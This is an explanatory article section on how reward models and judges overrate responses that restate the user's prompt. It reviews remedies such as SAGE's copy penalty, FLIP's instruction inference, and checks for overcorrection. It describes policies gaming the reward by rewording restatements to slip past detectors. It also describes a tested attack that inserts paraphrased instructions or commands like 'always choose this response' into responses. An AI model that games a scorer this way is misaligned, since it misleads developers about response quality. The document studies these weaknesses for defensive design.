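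Nobody has tried this on echo, and it may or may not work. A restated question is a short opening, like "I'm not entirely sure, but", and the method handled that phrase well. But overlap, like agreement, is also a relation between the response and the user's message, and the method failed on agreement. A developer could build the direction from responses with a restatement and the same responses with matched controls. This would take a small set of examples and no retraining. The direction might capture only a familiar phrase such as "To stop your", so the test responses should restate their questions in other ways.

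### Penalizing copies during policy training

The developer can also leave the reward model alone and subtract points when the policy repeats its input. Wang and colleagues did this in SAGE, their system for rewriting search queries. If $q_0$ is the user's query and $q$ the rewritten one, the rule is

$$r_{\text{final}} = \begin{cases} r - p & \text{if } q = q_0 \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

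The researchers describe a penalty $p$ of 0.05 in the text but report results for 0.02. Telling the model to explore, instead of to keep any query it couldn't improve, raised the retrieval score (nDCG) from 0.671 to 0.694. Adding the penalty lowered the score to 0.692, which they think is because some original queries were already the best choice. Before penalizing echo in a chatbot, a developer should likewise check whether the chatbot has been told to echo.

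The rule penalizes only exact copies, so a policy can avoid the penalty by changing one word. The table compares this rule with a penalty of 0.05 times the F1 overlap between the two queries. The original query is "How do I stop my basil plant from wilting".

| Rewritten query | SAGE's rule | Penalty scaled by overlap |
|---|---|---|
| How do I stop my basil plant from wilting | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| Please, how do I stop my basil plant from wilting | 0 | 0.047 |
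| How can I stop my basil plant from wilting | 0 | 0.044 |
| Why do basil leaves wilt and how often should the plant be watered | 0 | 0.018 |

SAGE's rule doesn't penalize the near-copies at all. They would also count as changed queries, so the policy's rate of nearly 100% under the penalty doesn't show how many rewrites were substantially different. Scaling the penalty by overlap penalizes near-copies, but it also lowers the last query's score for mentioning basil.

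SAGE's rule would do almost nothing in a chatbot, because a response that restates the question is hardly ever identical to the prompt. The penalty would have to depend on a detector, and the policy could learn to restate the question in ways the detector misses. Suppose a restatement earns 0.25 points and the developer subtracts 0.25 whenever the detector finds one. If the detector finds 80% of copied restatements and 20% of reworded ones, copying still earns 0.05 points on average and rewording earns 0.20, so training would favor rewording.

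A fixed penalty is also hard to set, because the policy's responses change during training. *ODIN* tested a penalty proportional to length and found that it helped, but less than separating length from quality in the reward model.

### Inferring the instruction from the response

FLIP scores a response by how well it reveals the instruction behind it. Wang, Brahman and colleagues designed it for small language models, which are poor at judging responses directly. The scoring model sees only the response and receives the request "Infer a single instruction that would most plausibly generate the given response." If $x$ is the original instruction and $x'$ the inferred one, the reward is

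$$r(x, y) = F_1(x, x'),$$

the word overlap between the two instructions. When a conversation has earlier turns, the model sees those as well. When there is a system prompt, the model also sees the user's message and infers only the system prompt.

A response to the wrong request should lead the model to infer the wrong instruction. Given a polished answer about how to stop basil from flowering, the model would infer a question about flowering, which shares fewer words with the question about wilting. FLIP can also catch some factual errors. If a response names the panda as the animal that symbolizes the United States, the model may infer a question about China.

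The researchers tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on subsets of RewardBench2. Each item has four responses, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They compared FLIP with asking the same models to rate each response, compare pairs or rank all four. For each subset, the table gives the average accuracy of FLIP and of the best of these judging methods.

| Subset | Best judging method | FLIP |
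|---|---|---|
| Focus (staying on topic) | 27.3% | 59.6% |
| Factuality | 20.0% | 27.9% |
| Precise instructions | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| Math | 21.2% | 27.2% |

FLIP's large advantage appears only on the Focus subset, which tests the error it was designed to catch. On the other subsets, FLIP performs close to guessing. Several scores for models used as ordinary judges are far below 25%, including 2.1% for one model on Focus, so part of the gap may come from small models failing to give a usable judgment. The advantage nearly disappears with stronger models; on Focus, GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with FLIP and 73.4% as an ordinary judge.

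FLIP also worked as a reward for training a policy. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 62.3% across five benchmarks before training. Training with FLIP raised the average to 64.6% or 64.9%, depending on the scoring model, compared with 63.5% or 64.1% when the same models rated responses directly.

FLIP has the same weakness against echo as Ragas' answer relevance metric, because an instruction is easy to infer from a response that copies it. The table uses invented inferences to show how this might affect the watering advice.

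| Response | Inferred instruction | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | When should I water my plant? | 0.40 |
| Reworded restatement, then advice | How can I keep my potted herb from drooping? | 0.44 |
| Copied restatement, then advice | How can I stop my basil plant from wilting? | 0.89 |

The researchers acknowledge that a response can attack FLIP by copying the instruction. They tested a version of this attack by inserting a paraphrase of the instruction, written by GPT-5-mini, into a rejected response. They also inserted commands such as "always choose this response". FLIP remained more accurate than the judging methods at every model size, but it started with a large lead, so the attack may still have had a large effect. A paraphrase may also be a weaker attack than a copy, as it is in the table, because the reward counts exact words. The researchers chose paraphrases because they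 consider verbatim copies trivial to detect, but this protects FLIP only if the developer adds a detector.

They also reply that openings restating the prompt often accompany good answers and are rare, though the rate varies between models. Copying fell during their training run. But the link with good answers comes from responses written before anyone rewarded restatement, and a policy could add the same opening to a bad answer. Removing copied text before the model infers the instruction would be a sensible safeguard, but it would miss reworded restatements.

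### When the correction goes too far

A scorer that penalizes useful repetition is as biased as one that rewards echoing the prompt. The most obvious problem is that it discourages exact terms. If a patient who takes several drugs asks whether metformin is safe with alcohol, an answer that replaces "metformin" with "your medicine" to avoid a penalty could be dangerous.

A filter that removes copied spans can hide the most important part of a response from the scorer. If a customer asks a chatbot to cancel order 4417 and keep order 4471, the filter would remove the order numbers from the confirmation "I'll cancel 4417 and keep 4471". The filter would also harm answers about documents. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks what it requires needs the exact wording, but a model that avoids copying might change "reasonable efforts" to "best efforts", which can mean something different in law.

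Attempts to remove other biases have overshot in this way. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers, now penalize wordy correct ones. The strength of a correction also matters. In one reward model, the correlation between preferred confidence level and actual correctness was 0.350 before the researchers corrected its preference for confident answers, 0.353 with a half-strength correction, and 0.129 at full strength.

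Developers can check for overcorrection by running the audit on two sets of responses. In the first set, the restatement serves no purpose, so adding it should not change the score. In the second, it confirms an order, names a drug or quotes a contract, so removing it should lower the score. If a remedy changes the overlap effect in the first set from 0.25 points to −0.20, it has replaced the original bias with one nearly as large in the opposite direction.

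### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing restated text | Good for queries inserted into passages | Damage to answers that need the prompt's words | Rewording the restatement |
| Scoring a paraphrase | Indirect | A model call per response | None needed, since the restatement survives |
| Asking the judge for reasons | Mixed, and varies by model | More good answers rejected | A restatement that reads like an answer |
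| Using domain experts | Observational | Pay and time | Restatements that experts also overrate |
| Balanced pairs or ties | Untested for echo | New training data | Kinds of restatement missing from the pairs |
| Separate head, as in ODIN | Good for length, untested for echo | Retraining and some accuracy | Overlap that the chosen measure misses |
| Correcting a finished reward model | Good for length and uncertainty, poor for agreement | A set of paired examples and some accuracy | Phrasing unlike the examples |
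| Penalty for exact copies | Query rewriting only | A slightly lower retrieval score | Changing one word |
| FLIP | Good for off-topic answers with small models | A model call per response | Copying the instruction |

Removing a useless opening before scoring is the best first step for a developer who only needs to choose among finished responses. It requires no retraining, and the user still sees the full response. Ties are more attractive for someone already training a reward model, because they target restatement directly and are less likely to overcorrect than pairs in which the restating response always loses. A penalty in policy training is harder to recommend on its own, because it can train the policy to restate the prompt in ways the detector misses.
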